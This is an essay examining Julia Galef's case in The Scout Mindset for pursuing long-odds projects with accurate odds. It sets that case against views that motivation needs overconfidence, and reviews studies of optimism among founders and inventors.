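# Julia Galef's case for pursuing long-odds projects with accurate odds

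## Galef's case for ambition with accurate odds

Julia Galef is a writer and podcast host who covers how people reason and make decisions. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on applying ideas from cognitive science, economics and philosophy to everyday problems. Her book *The Scout Mindset: Why Some People See Things Clearly and Others Don't* came out in April 2021 (Penguin Random House, 2021). In one chapter, Galef argues that people can commit themselves to a project they know will probably fail, if the project is a good enough bet.

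The book's title comes from a military metaphor. Galef calls the motivation to see things as they are, rather than as one wishes they were, scout mindset. Soldier mindset is the motivation to defend what one believes or wants to be true against evidence that threatens it. A scout may hope for a bridge across the river, she told the physicist Sean Carroll on Mindscape's *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, but doesn't want to draw one on the map where none exists. Everyone is a mixture of the two. The same person can be a scout about the address of an appointment and a soldier about politics, because a wrong address means a missed appointment, while a wrong political opinion does no direct harm to the person who holds it and may please their friends.

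Galef reached this view partly through disappointment with her own teaching. She had assumed that people who learned about cognitive biases and logical fallacies would reason better. But she told host Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021) that many of them only got better at spotting other people's errors. They lacked the desire to find out whether they were wrong themselves.

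That wish competes with other motives. According to *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, a chapter-by-chapter summary, chapter 2 of the book describes six things people protect by deceiving themselves: comfort, self-esteem, morale, persuasiveness, image and belonging. Morale here means getting oneself to do hard things. In chapter 8, "Motivation Without Self-Deception", Galef responds to the claim that morale depends on false beliefs.

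### The view she opposes

Galef calls that claim the self-belief model. According to this model, people who convince themselves that they will succeed attempt harder things and keep going after setbacks, so their optimism turns out to be correct. In the strong version she described to Greenberg, company founders have to feel certain of success, against the evidence, or they won't work hard enough to have a decent chance. Some investors hold this view. Greenberg once suggested to a venture capitalist that founders could be motivated by a calculated gamble, and the investor replied that this never works and that a founder simply has to believe.

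Galef's alternative is the calculated gamble. What moves a scout, she writes, is the thought "This is a bet worth taking." Whether a bet is worth taking depends on its expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. For a project that either succeeds or fails, that comes to

(chance of success × value of success) + (chance of failure × value of failure),

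where the value of failure is usually a negative number.

Galef gives the example of a bet on one roll of a die. A six wins $1,000 and any other number loses $1, so the expected value is one sixth of $1,000 minus five sixths of $1, or about $166. The player has a five in six chance of losing but should play anyway, and doesn't need to believe that a six is coming to justify the bet.

The die bet leaves a lot of room for error, though. With $1,000 to win and $1 to lose, it would still break even if the chance of winning were one in 1,001, so a player could be wildly wrong about the odds and still be right to roll. Few real projects have that much margin. Galef grants that founding a company is far messier than rolling a die, and that both the probabilities and the payoffs are hard to estimate. She thinks a rough estimate is often enough to show that a long shot is worth taking, but it has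 to be honest, and much of chapter 8 explains why.

### What accurate odds are good for

Galef uses "accurate odds" to mean probabilities that fit the evidence, so that things a person gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Overconfidence means giving success a higher probability than the evidence supports. She offers three reasons to prefer the accurate estimate even when an inflated one feels better.

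Accurate odds help, first, in choosing between goals. A hypothetical project costs 2 million whether or not it works and pays 10 million if it does, so it breaks even at a 20% chance of success. If the true chance is 10%, the expected payoff is 1 million, for an expected loss of 1 million. A founder who has talked herself into 60% expects a payoff of 6 million and a net gain of 4 million. She may then work superbly on a project she should not have chosen.

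Overconfidence can also lead to a bad choice when the true odds are above break-even. If the true chance is 30%, the project is worth 1 million, and the founder who believes the chance is 60% is right that it is better than doing nothing. But if she could choose a duller project worth 2 million, her inflated estimate will lead her to turn it down. Galef's question for this situation is whether a goal is worth pursuing "compared to other things I could do instead", a line that a reader's *Book Review* quotes from the chapter.

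Galef had faced that question herself when she was considering a career in the theatre, according to the essay *Self-belief vs. the odds*. She asked working actors about the odds, which were poor. Of some 49,000 members of the American stage actors' union, about 17,000 were working in 2013, at a median income of $7,500. One successful actor told her "Screw the odds" and warned that worrying about failure would bring it on. Another friend in show business agreed that the work was hard to get and asked whether acting was really the only career she could be excited about, which it wasn't. Galef allows that the same odds might have been worth taking for someone with more talent, or with a passion for nothing else. She objects that the first actor's advice gave her no way to tell whether she was such a person.

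Accurate odds are also useful after the choice, when circumstances change and the plan has to be revised. Galef's example is Shellye Archambeau, who was set on becoming chief executive of a major technology company. As she was nearing the top, the dot-com bubble burst, and Silicon Valley filled with sought-after executives looking for the same jobs. Archambeau saw that her chances had dropped and stopped requiring that the company be top-tier. Zaplet, a firm close to bankruptcy, hired her, and she built it into MetricStream, which is worth over $400 million according to the review. Someone committed to believing in the original goal would have had trouble noticing that it needed to change.

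Galef told Carroll that an entrepreneur should make the best decision available, act on it for a set period, and reconsider it at a natural break such as a quarterly meeting, or when sales come in surprisingly low. Scout mindset concerns what people believe, and a person can act decisively on an uncertain belief.

Accurate odds also help a person decide how much to stake. Someone who thinks a venture has a 60% chance might reasonably put most of her savings into it and invite her friends to do the same. At 10%, she would expect them all to lose their money nine times out of ten. Elon Musk reasoned this way about Tesla, the electric car company. In May 2016, he said he had wanted to provide 99% of the first large round of funding himself because he thought the chances were so low that he didn't want to lose other people's money (Fortune, 2016).

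### Bezos and Musk

Musk and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, are Galef's main evidence that people can work this way. Both are famous for their drive and built enormous companies, and both have said they expected to fail.

Bezos was a 30-year-old vice president at a New York investment firm in 1994 when he decided to sell books over the internet. His fullest account of the odds is in Academy of Achievement's *Jeffrey P. Bezos*, an interview from the Academy's 2001 summit in San Antonio, an event that Smith (2025) also describes. He began with a base rate, the share of similar projects that succeed, which he put at about 10% for start-ups. He then gave himself "triple the normal odds", or 30%. According to Galef, he was allowing for his talent and his good idea. When his parents invested a few hundred thousand dollars, a large part of their life savings, he told them they had a 70% chance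 of losing all of it.

In his estimate, Bezos counted it as success if the company survived and its early investors were not wiped out, which is much less than what Amazon achieved. To weigh the prospect of failure, he imagined himself at 80, looking back. He was sure he wouldn't regret having tried and failed to take part in the growth of the internet, but that never having tried would haunt him. That made giving up a good job and a yearly bonus an easy decision, he said. His parents' savings were also at risk, and the accurate figure mattered morally because it let them decide knowing the odds.

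In March 2014 Musk told Scott Pelley, in CBS News' *Tesla and SpaceX* (2014), that he had thought Tesla would most likely fail, but he gave no number. He gave one in a talk at Stanford, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Overcoming Setbacks and Saving Tesla* (2015), where he said of Tesla and his rocket company SpaceX together that he had thought success "maybe 10% likely". He repeated 10% for Tesla in 2016. At the South by Southwest conference in 2018 he put both companies' chances at "less than 10%" and added that in 2002 he wouldn't let his friends invest, as BBC's *Elon Musk* records.

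Galef takes the 10% for SpaceX to have been the chance of even reaching orbit. She doesn't know whether Musk ever said precisely what would count as success for Tesla. Musk found failure bearable because it could still bring some benefit, which counts in an expected-value calculation. He told Pelley that even if Tesla went bankrupt, it could still have changed the common idea that an electric car had to be ugly, slow and boring "like a golf cart". On Galef's account of his thinking, a failed SpaceX could have made some progress for a later company to build on, bringing human settlement of other planets a little closer. When Pelley asked why he would try at all if he expected to fail, Musk answered, "If something's important enough you should try."

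Galef also describes Musk as having reasoned that failure would not ruin him personally. But he put his whole $180 million from the sale of PayPal into the two companies, according to CBS News, and by late 2008, after three failed launches and during a financial crisis, the money was gone. His brother Kimbal described him as in debt and "more than broke". SpaceX reached orbit with the last launch it could pay for, and Tesla closed its rescue financing on Christmas Eve, in the last hour possible. Musk may well have judged even this outcome tolerable, but it is a much harsher downside than the one Galef describes, and a reader who takes him as a model for how much to stake should know about it.

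All these estimates are also recollections. Bezos was speaking seven years after he made his decision, and Musk more than a decade after he started SpaceX. Both had succeeded by then, and long odds make success look more impressive. The founders' reported conduct at the time gives the estimates some support, since warning parents against investing or keeping friends from doing so suggests that a founder expects to lose. But the founders themselves are also the main witnesses to that conduct.

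The odds may not have been accurate either. In December 2024, at a conference that Benzinga identifies as the New York Times DealBook Summit, Bezos said he suspected that his frankness about the 70% had put off some investors in a funding round that took 60 meetings. He called that frankness perhaps "a little naive". Fortune (2025) quotes him as adding that, if anything, he had been "giving myself better odds than the real odds".

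Greenberg pointed out that if Musk's two companies each had an independent 10% chance of success, both would succeed only one time in a hundred, and Galef agreed that Musk had perhaps been underconfident. But the companies weren't independent, which weakens that inference. They had the same founder, relied on his fortune, and both nearly failed during the recession in 2008. If they could only have succeeded or failed together, the chance of both succeeding would have been one in ten.

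None of this matters much for Galef's immediate purpose. The strong self-belief model requires certainty, so a founder who worked ferociously while expecting to fail is a counterexample whether his true chance was 10% or 30%. But two such founders can't show that certainty wouldn't have helped them, or that their temperament is common among founders.

### Many bets

Galef thinks accepting the odds also has an emotional benefit. People who expect to win every time set themselves up for needless disappointment. She recommends that they expect variance, the scatter of good and bad results around the average, and judge themselves by the quality of their bets rather than by how each one turned out. She calls the resulting state equanimity. Bezos described something similar in 2001, when he was asked whether he had suffered from self-doubt or fear of failure. He said that believing in a 70% chance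 of failure "relieves the pressure of self-doubt". Since he already considered failure likely, he didn't have to agonize over whether the company would fail and could focus on using the early money to remove the biggest risks one at a time.

Making more long-odds bets raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Someone who makes ten independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of losing them all, and so about a 65% chance of at least one success. With twenty bets, that rises to 88%. Galef compares this to an investment portfolio, whose owner can stay calm about individual losses because the whole will probably grow, and says the same principle holds when a person makes the bets one after another over a lifetime.

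One success in ten attempts is reassuring only if it covers the cost of all ten. Ten runs of the project that costs 2 million and pays 10 million would cost 20 million, so a single success would leave the founder 10 million down. If the prize were 30 million, each attempt would have an expected value of plus 1 million, and one success in ten would put her 10 million ahead. Galef therefore adds the condition that the bets have positive expected value. The bets also have to be at least partly independent, since ten projects that all rest on one mistaken assumption will fail together. And the person has to be able to afford the next bet after losing the last, which brings back the question of how much to stake. A career has room for a limited number of ventures on the scale of Amazon, so the founder of one can't count on making enough bets for the results to average out. Greenberg suggested,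 and Galef agreed, that people learn from each attempt, so later bets may have better odds than earlier ones.

### How much she claims

Galef argued in the Noahpinion blog's interview *Julia Galef* that people overestimate the benefits of self-deception and can usually get those benefits in other ways, though she does not say that soldier mindset is useless.

The first part rests on present bias, the tendency to give immediate consequences too much weight relative to later ones. This bias leads people to eat the cupcake and put off the essay, and Galef argues that it also affects what they believe. A founder who tells herself that her company is sure to succeed feels good at once, but she may suffer later from a flaw in the business plan that she failed to notice. Some of the harm is hard to trace because one false belief needs others to support it. In an example from the book, a man who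 flatters himself about his attractiveness has to explain why women turn him down, decides that they are shallow, and must then explain away everyone who tells him otherwise. Each small self-deception also weakens his habit of checking his first answer, which he will want when the stakes are higher.

This argument is aimed at a theory that the economist Bryan Caplan calls rational irrationality, on which people are already good, unconsciously, at deceiving themselves only when it benefits them. If so, advice to be more of a scout would make them worse off. Present bias is a reason to expect people to err consistently towards too much soldier mindset. It doesn't show how large the error is or that it occurs in every case, and Galef doesn't claim that it does. She told Carroll that she had never seen an adequate defence of the claim that everyone is always better off seeing the truth. She argues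 instead that most people would gain from being somewhat more truth-seeking than they are by default.

The second part depends on each benefit of self-deception having a substitute. For morale, Galef's substitute is the expected value of the bet. She expects it to motivate people when they decide to take a risk and when they step back and ask whether they chose well. For daily motivation, she relies on more immediate goals, such as shipping a product by the end of the week.

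## The case that hard work needs more belief than the odds support

Sam Altman, who has run the start-up investor Y Combinator and the AI company OpenAI, has watched thousands of founders. In *How To Be Successful*, he writes that the most successful people he knows believe in themselves "almost to the point of delusion", and he advises readers to have almost too much self-belief. He gives this advice partly because he thinks keeping up one's own morale and a team's is among the hardest parts of most endeavours, and nearly impossible without a lot of self-belief.

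Altman's benchmark for conviction is Musk, who once showed him around the SpaceX factory and talked about sending large rockets to Mars with a look of "absolute certainty". Musk says he gave SpaceX a 10% chance. These accounts could both be right. On Clearer Thinking, Galef distinguished social confidence, a self-assured manner, from epistemic confidence, how sure a person is that something is true. Altman saw Musk's manner and could only guess how sure he was. Altman doesn't recommend delusion, either, and writes that truth-seeking is often painful but is what separates self-belief from self-delusion. His position is milder than that of Greenberg's venture capitalist, who thought a founder simply has to believe.

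The Zen teacher Yasutani held a view closer to the venture capitalist's. Gwern's *On Really Trying* quotes an exchange in which a student asks Yasutani how to realize his true nature when he knows so little about it. Yasutani answers that the student must first be convinced he can: "The conviction creates determination, and the determination zeal." He says a student who is unsure he can won't awaken, however long he meditates.

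Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, also collects stories of people who did better because they believed something false. Three Ms. Pac-Man players in Montana had almost given up on the game's later boards when they heard that other players had learned to group the ghosts on those boards. They worked on it for five days straight and found a way, then learned that they had misunderstood and that nobody had done it before. As a student at Berkeley, George Dantzig solved two famous open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework.

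These stories are good evidence that a false belief can sometimes help, but people retell them because they ended well. A magazine would not have written about a false rumour that only wasted five days of three players' time. The players and Dantzig also believed that the problem could be solved, which is different from believing that they were sure to solve it. True information can have the same effect. After Google's DeepMind showed that AI could predict protein structures, David Baker's laboratory built its own program without DeepMind's code, encouraged by knowing that such methods could work.

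In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that he had yet to meet a successful scientist who couldn't exaggerate the importance of their work. He believed that a researcher without "a delusional sense of significance" would wilt under many small failures and rare successes. Xconomy's *Nine Lessons for Innovators from a Nobel Prize-Winning Psychologist* (2013) applied the remark to start-ups. Kahneman's scientists exaggerate the value of success, not its probability. But doubling either has the same effect on a bet's expected value, so a scientist with accurate odds could still be badly wrong about whether the bet was worth taking.

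### Choosing a project and staying with it

Galef would replace self-deception with the thought that the bet is a good one. That is a reason to choose a project, but it may not keep someone working on it. Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for learning, raises this problem in *The Scout Mindset*, his notes on Galef's book. He likes that Galef recognizes that self-deception meets emotional needs, so anyone who gives it up has to meet those needs some other way. On morale, though, he finds that she mostly argues that people would be better off without the self-deceptions that motivate them. She suggests that seeing the truth can be liberating, but he doubts that this serves the same function. Bezos's relief from self-doubt, for example, may have made failure easier to contemplate, but that is different from wanting to get to work.

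A reader of Galef's interview with the economist Noah Smith had a similar doubt. The reader loved mathematics but, as a graduate student, found it very dispiriting to spend the days trying proof strategies that probably wouldn't work in order to find the few that did. The reader suspected that most people find it much easier to delude themselves about the odds than to motivate themselves to take a long shot worth taking.

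In *Grit*, the philosophers Morton and Paul (2019) ask why people give up on goals they still value as much as ever. Weak willpower can't be the whole answer, since someone who skips a day's writing can start again tomorrow, and some people who quit were never much tempted to avoid the work. Morton and Paul argue that people often quit because setbacks are evidence that they may not succeed. Most writers who collect rejections never find recognition, so a novelist who becomes less confident with each rejection is responding sensibly. Those who persevere tend to have what Morton and Paul call "epistemic resilience", a way of responding to the same setbacks that preserves their confidence.

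Morton and Paul agree with Galef that a rational person need not be nearly certain of success, and they think some people sustained by delusional optimism ought to quit. But they also argue that committing to a goal can properly change how a person reasons about abandoning it. The discussion note *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that they must then explain how deliberation before the commitment fits with deliberation after it. Galef's entrepreneur faces the same difficulty at the quarterly review. If she demands stronger evidence for stopping than she did for starting, the review will favour carrying on.

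Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, leaves the odds alone. Two novelists have each had six rejections. They want success equally and agree that it's unlikely, yet one gives up and the other keeps revising. Catherine Rioux's explanation is that the second has a kind of hope that directs his attention to how good success would be and away from how improbable it is. She uses a decision theory by Lara Buchak in which a person can give a chance of success, p, more or less weight than p itself. For a project that either succeeds or fails, its value is

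value of failure + r(p) × (value of success − value of failure),

where the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is just p, this is ordinary expected value. Take the project that costs 2 million, pays 10 million and has a 10% chance. Its expected value is minus 1 million. For someone whose r(p) is the square root of p, the 10% chance has a weight of about 0.32 and the project is worth about plus 1.2 million. Such a person can persevere without any mistake about the odds. But this gives up Galef's test of a good bet, because it approves projects that lose money on average.

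Confidence doesn't always produce persistence, either. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem can be solved, and that if it can, each attempt has a 10% chance of solving it. After five failures, she should still think there is a 37% chance that it can be solved. A colleague who overrates her ability, and thinks each attempt at a solvable problem has a 50% chance of success, will be down to 3% after five failures, because she takes them as strong evidence that the problem is impossible. For overconfidence to keep people going, it has to be about whether the problem can be solved.

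### Yudkowsky's 70%

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran into this problem while trying to get other people to work with him. In a short post, he wrote that most people seem to need far too much faith in a project in order to stick to it. His own projects include work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend; the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality; and a popular Harry Potter fan novel. He thought most people wouldn't have continued with any of these three past the first few months of real difficulty unless they had given it around ten times the chance of success that he gave it at the start. In his view, they need to believe the chance is something like 70%, and below that, the thought that the project might not work makes it very hard to continue.

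No one can reach that number for a long shot through good reasoning. Yudkowsky believes that people can often justify odds far higher than a modest outsider would allow, even a hundred times higher in the case of his novel. But a hundred times one in a million is still only one in ten thousand. He didn't want to cheer people on artificially every time he needed their help, and he asked whether anyone had solved the problem without bad reasoning or amazing charisma. After a reader reminded him, he added the option of paying people a lot of money to work on an interesting problem.

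The 70% figure is Yudkowsky's impression, and he gives no data for it. Still, it exposes a gap in Galef's evidence. Yudkowsky is talking about group projects, and he exempts people who are madly driven to do the thing themselves. Bezos and Musk fit that exemption well, so their example is little evidence of whether an employee or a volunteer could work hard at the same odds. One commenter pointed out that venture capitalists seem to have no trouble finding founders who work incredibly hard with less than a 30% chance of success, but founders are also unusually driven, and many of them may not believe their odds are that low.

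Another commenter asked why people shouldn't give up if they aren't driven, aren't getting paid and don't expect success. Such people may never have accepted that the project was so valuable, and may find it easier to plead a lack of motivation than to say so. That probably explains some cases. A reply in the same discussion described a more difficult case, in which a person would be excited enough by a 70% chance of success and agrees that the work is also worth doing at 30%, but still can't find the motivation at 30%. If the project breaks even at 10%, it is worth doing at either chance of success, though the work feels very different.

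When people need to believe their odds are high, their friends can also become reluctant to give them accurate estimates. One commenter struggled with whether to tell friends that their projects would probably fail, even though those projects seemed the right ones to work on. A friend who keeps quiet protects their morale but withholds the kind of information that Bezos gave his parents.

Galef conceded to Greenberg that expected value helps people choose a project and look back on the choice, while nearer goals drive the daily work. This partly answers Matuschak, because it means Galef never intended expected value to sustain morale by itself. Working toward nearer goals also lets people be confident about most of what they do without deceiving themselves. If a project consists of twenty steps, each with a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones are complete, the project has about a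 12% chance of success. Someone working on it can expect this month's step to succeed while still expecting the project to fail.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had heard of a similar method from a couple of former product managers at Bay Area technology companies. They agreed that a manager there has to project near-certainty. They chose an intermediate goal that the team could almost certainly reach, that would probably be useful in itself, and that brought the larger, less likely goal closer. This only works when a project can be divided that way. The graduate student's proofs couldn't be, because every day's work was uncertain, and a project that depends on one untested idea may have no useful halfway point.

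Other commenters suggested looking for benefits that survive failure, such as skills, friendships, enjoyment, a salary or the respect that comes from having tried. These raise the value of failure in Galef's calculation, so they are honest reasons to work as well as comforts. Another commenter had found that people would attempt less likely things if failing hurt less. It helps them to see a failure as the result of a sensible experiment rather than as proof that they were arrogant to try. But telling people this is not enough to change what failure means to them. The post persuaded one reader to make more long-odds applications, and the reader reported more failures and also some unexpected successes. A failure could still affect this reader's mood for days or weeks.

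### Bad for the founder, good for everyone else

Galef (2017), in *When is overconfidence useful if ever*, describes an argument that overconfidence may benefit society even if it doesn't benefit the overconfident person. In the argument's example, ten thousand entrepreneurs wrongly expect to create the next Google and end up worse off, but society gets one Google.

Wei Dai, in *Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality*, argues that self-interested people with accurate odds will do too little scientific research. Scientific knowledge is a public good, meaning that everyone can use a discovery whether or not they helped to pay for it, so the discoverer receives only a small part of the benefit. In his example, 100 people all give an idea a 99% chance of being true. Finding a flaw, if there is one, would cost one person $1 and be worth $10 to each of them. The expected benefit to the person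 who looks is 1% of $10, or 10 cents, so nobody looks, although the expected benefit to the group is $10. Someone who wrongly gives the idea only an 80% chance, and is therefore overconfident about refuting it, expects a benefit of $2 and does the work.

*On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) gives a different reason why a group might gain from having overconfident members. When most people follow the herd, their actions don't reveal what they privately know. Overconfident entrepreneurs act on their own information, and others can learn from what they do. In this model, these entrepreneurs also make more mistakes and "die" more often, so the group does best with a limited proportion of them. There is also some evidence from business. In *Overconfident Innovation*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a study of large public companies from 1980 to 1994.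 Firms with overconfident chief executives had more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. A patent count leaves out the cost of failed projects, so it doesn't show whether society benefited overall.

A subsidy or prestige might motivate the search without false beliefs. In Wei Dai's example, a grant of a little over 90 cents would make the search worthwhile for someone with accurate odds, and would cost each member of the group about a penny. Prestige usually rewards success and not the attempt, so it would have to be worth at least $90 to whoever found the flaw. Wei Dai rules out such arrangements by assuming that the group can't cheaply collect taxes or enforce contracts. Commenters suggested drawing lots or taking turns. Someone objected that taking turns would require coordination, and got the reply that drawing lots would too, and that people can coordinate.

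Real societies do fund research, which weakens the case for overconfidence, but funders have to work out which long shots deserve the money. Overconfident people pursue long shots without being selected, though they will pursue a hopeless idea as readily as a promising one. Wei Dai also raises a second problem, which funding may not solve: people are worse at finding flaws in arguments whose conclusions they believe. A commenter proposed assigning people to act as sceptics, much as a court assigns lawyers to opposite sides. Wei Dai later argued that overconfident researchers would accept lower pay and so win many of the subsidized jobs anyway.

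Even if the argument is right, it gives an individual founder no selfish reason to become overconfident, because she bears the loss and most of the benefit goes to other people. If she cares about those people, she can count their benefit as part of the value of success, and may then find the bet worth taking at its true odds.

### Conviction without a false forecast

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the self-belief model rests on confusing a feeling with a belief. He imagines two swimmers about to start a ten-person race. One knows she has a 17% chance of winning. The other has ignored the odds and is certain she will win, and according to common wisdom, she will push harder. Soares replies that the useful part of her certainty is a state of excitement and focus, which is separate from any belief about the world. The first swimmer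 can enter the same state while still believing her chance is 17%. Soares says the way to do this differs from person to person. When he starts to feel hopeful, he mostly just avoids suppressing the feeling with reminders that he will probably fail.

Soares and Galef agree about keeping the forecast accurate but differ over where the motivation comes from. Galef's scout is motivated by judging that the bet is a good one, while Soares's swimmer can feel convinced without considering the odds or the stakes. Her conviction is closer to the morale Matuschak found missing. But a race is short, and she has already decided to swim it. A researcher has years in which to consider quitting, and feeling certain for that long might begin to affect the estimate. Soares distrusts the feeling of certainty in arguments, where he learned as a child to associate it with bad reasoning.

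Galef described much the same separation in 2017. She knew several people who could be cheerfully confident about a project while giving it a low chance of success, and they seemed to inspire confidence in others. She was unsure how many people could learn to do this, and wrote that if it is too difficult for most, overconfidence might be the best available patch in some cases.

In *Believing In*, Salamon (2024), who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality with Galef, argues that people who say they "believe in" a project mean that they are investing in it, or that it would be worth investing in, rather than that they expect it to succeed. Her example is Bob, who is putting a great deal into a new bakery and will probably persist through considerable hardship, but who won't be too surprised if it fails. A full description of Bob would include both his strong commitment and his modest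 forecast.

Salamon's "believing in" is close to Galef's calculated gamble, since it holds that people should believe in projects they expect to repay the effort. But Galef's gamble is mainly a way to make and review a choice, while believing in a project also guides the work afterwards. Salamon might "believe in" finishing a difficult email in three hours while predicting that it will take longer. The target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence better than a realistic estimate that allows for interruptions would. A reviewer of the essay objected that this example looks like ordinary motivated reasoning, a semi-aware self-deception that gets the work done. The objection has some merit if the three hours start to feel like a forecast. Salamon's test for deception is whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see how the speaker arrived at it.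 A chief executive who inflates a company's prospects to attract investors fails that test, but one who openly commits to a plan that might not work can pass.

Salamon had to learn to keep acting to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't, and she spent about 20 hours practicing this in difficult games. She thinks it was hard at first partly because each missed target hurt her ego. Two other people reported learning something similar, and one reader called the essay a major boost to their motivation. These accounts suggest that some people can learn the skill, though all of them were already interested in this kind of thinking. Salamon has less to offer on Yudkowsky's difficulty, which was with groups. She sees no obstacle in principle to a team working this way, and asks readers how well it has gone for their teams.

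## What studies of optimism and founders show

According to the self-belief model, people who expect to succeed work harder and so succeed more often. Psychologists can test this by changing people's expectations before a task and then watching what they do. Researchers can't assign founders to be optimists, so they mostly compare optimistic founders with less optimistic ones, who may differ in other ways too.

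### Optimism, persistence and results

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, first asked what people think optimism is good for. Eighty Americans recruited online read about characters such as Jane, who had just invested in a business with a 65% chance of success. They then said what Jane should believe her chance was. They recommended more optimism when Jane needed motivation to work hard than when she had to make decisions based on the odds. Participants therefore leaned towards Galef's view on choosing a project and the self-belief model on carrying it out.

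The psychologists then tested the advice about motivation. They gave 203 people a short practice test in maths and randomly told each person that they would probably get either 70% or 30% of the real test right. Those told 70% expected to score 68%, and those told 30% expected to score 47%. They actually scored 45% and 44%. Another 51 people, who knew how the experiment worked, had predicted that the two groups would score 67% and 55%.

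The second group expected a score close to its real one, so the experiment in effect compared overconfident people with accurate ones. The overconfident group scored about one percentage point higher. With about a hundred people in each group, a true benefit of six or seven points is still possible, but the 12-point benefit the outsiders predicted is very unlikely. When the psychologists repeated the experiment in person at Berkeley, the two groups scored 54.4% and 54.0%.

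The maths test allowed at most 90 seconds a question, which left little room for persistence. Another experiment used puzzles from *Where's Waldo?*, a children's book in which the reader hunts for one small figure in a crowded picture. The 310 participants could give up on any of the 12 puzzles at any time. Those told they were good at the task searched for 15.0 minutes on average, compared with 12.4 minutes for those told they were bad at it. The self-belief model was right about persistence, but the optimists found Waldo 5.6 times and the others 5.3 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Observers had predicted that the optimists would find him 8.1 times and the others 6.1 times.

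Tenney and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment with 64 undergraduates. Students whose confidence the experimenter had raised completed more word problems but didn't get more of them right.

These tasks took a few minutes and paid very little, and participants lost almost nothing by giving up. An advantage too small to detect over 12 puzzles might matter over ten years of building a company. The experiments also compared high expectations with moderate ones, and nobody had to keep working after hearing that the chance of success was 10%. The results show that people overestimate how much optimism improves performance on a particular task, but, as The Psychologist noted, they don't show that optimism is useless as a broad approach to life. Tenney told the David Eccles School of Business that people will expect and value optimism from an entrepreneur pitching to investors,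 whether or not it helps the entrepreneur perform.

### Starting a company and running it well

Founders are optimistic. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 members of an American small-business association who had recently started or acquired a business. On average they gave their own business an 8.1 in 10 chance of success, and a third gave it 10 in 10. Only 5% put their chances below 5 in 10. Earlier studies had found that at least half of new businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

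The survey did not define "success", and a business that its owner sells at a profit has changed hands without failing. But the same owners gave businesses like their own only a 5.9 in 10 chance of success, and 68% rated their own odds above those of similar firms. Their optimism was also almost unrelated to their preparation. Education, experience, starting capital and other factors that earlier research had linked to success together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds they gave themselves.

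The median owner worked at least 60 hours a week, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that optimism makes this easier. With so few doubters in the sample, it's hard to tell whether it does. The owners had also committed themselves before the survey, and people tend to talk up an option after choosing it, so the survey can't show how confident they were when they decided. Nesta's *Optimism and entrepreneurship* cites a survey of 6,000 American entrepreneurs, who were more optimistic than other people of similar age, wealth and education. This doesn't show whether they were optimistic before they started their businesses.

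Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2019), in *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, could check this because they had measures of optimism from when everyone was still an employee. Their data came from the British Household Panel Survey, which followed the same people from 1991 to 2008. Each year, participants reported whether they expected to be better off financially in a year's time, and the next year they reported whether they were. The researchers counted people who regularly expected better than they got as optimists. Of nearly 8,000 employees, 618 later became self-employed business owners. Employees whose optimism was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between people, were 21% more likely to make that move.

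Business owners with below-average optimism earned about 32% more than those with above-average optimism, after adjusting for their earlier pay and other characteristics. Each additional standard deviation of optimism was associated with earning £283 less a month, about a fifth of average earnings, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to twice as large.

Optimists could earn less than pessimists even if they ran their businesses just as well, because they accept worse odds. If a project breaks even at a 20% chance of success, a founder who doubles every probability will start it when the true chance is 10%, while one who halves every probability will wait until it is 40%. If both then work equally well, the pessimist will succeed four times as often.

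Dawson and colleagues favour this explanation. They argue that if false beliefs mainly led people to run their businesses badly, realists should earn the most. Instead, earnings fell steadily as optimism rose. They acknowledge that optimism might also affect how people run a business. The data on owners' earnings leave out every pessimist who turned down a good opportunity, so the pessimists' higher earnings don't show that pessimism is better.

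This study's most serious weakness as a test of the self-belief model is that it adjusts for hours worked. If optimism raises earnings by making people work longer, the comparison leaves out some of that benefit. Most of these owners also ran small businesses, so their average earnings are weak evidence about a start-up whose founder hopes for one enormous success.

Optimism also affects when people stop. In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007), Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza studied independent inventors who had been advised to give up by evaluations that predicted results well. After the advice, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, and someone who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Inventors' overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference. Adomdza's *Why Do Inventors Continue When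 Experts Say Stop?* found the same pattern among clients of a Canadian evaluation agency, and also found an effect among inventors who overestimated their control over events.

The inventors who carried on showed the same kind of persistence as people in the Waldo experiment, but with real money at stake, and it was probably bad for most of them. The evidence comes from a survey, though, and having the best ideas may have made some inventors both more hopeful and more willing to spend. The spending figures also don't show how many of those who carried on turned out to be right.

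Evidence on how well optimists run their companies is more mixed. Hmieleski and Baron (2009), in *Entrepreneurs' Optimism and New Venture Performance*, found that companies with more optimistic founders grew less in revenue and employment. The relationship was stronger for founders who had started companies before and for those in fast-changing industries. According to the blog post *Optimism*, the sample was 207 founders whose firms were 5.7 years old on average, so it would have missed many companies that failed early. The study measured founders' general tendency to expect good things, not whether they overestimated their own company's odds of success. The correlation also doesn't show whether optimism slowed growth or optimists chose worse projects.

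Other researchers have found the opposite. *Social networks as mediator in entrepreneurial optimism and new venture performance* reports that, among 142 Chinese entrepreneurs, the more optimistic ones had larger social networks and better-performing ventures. *Thanks, but No Thanks* also reports rewards for highly optimistic founders, though they received less outside funding.

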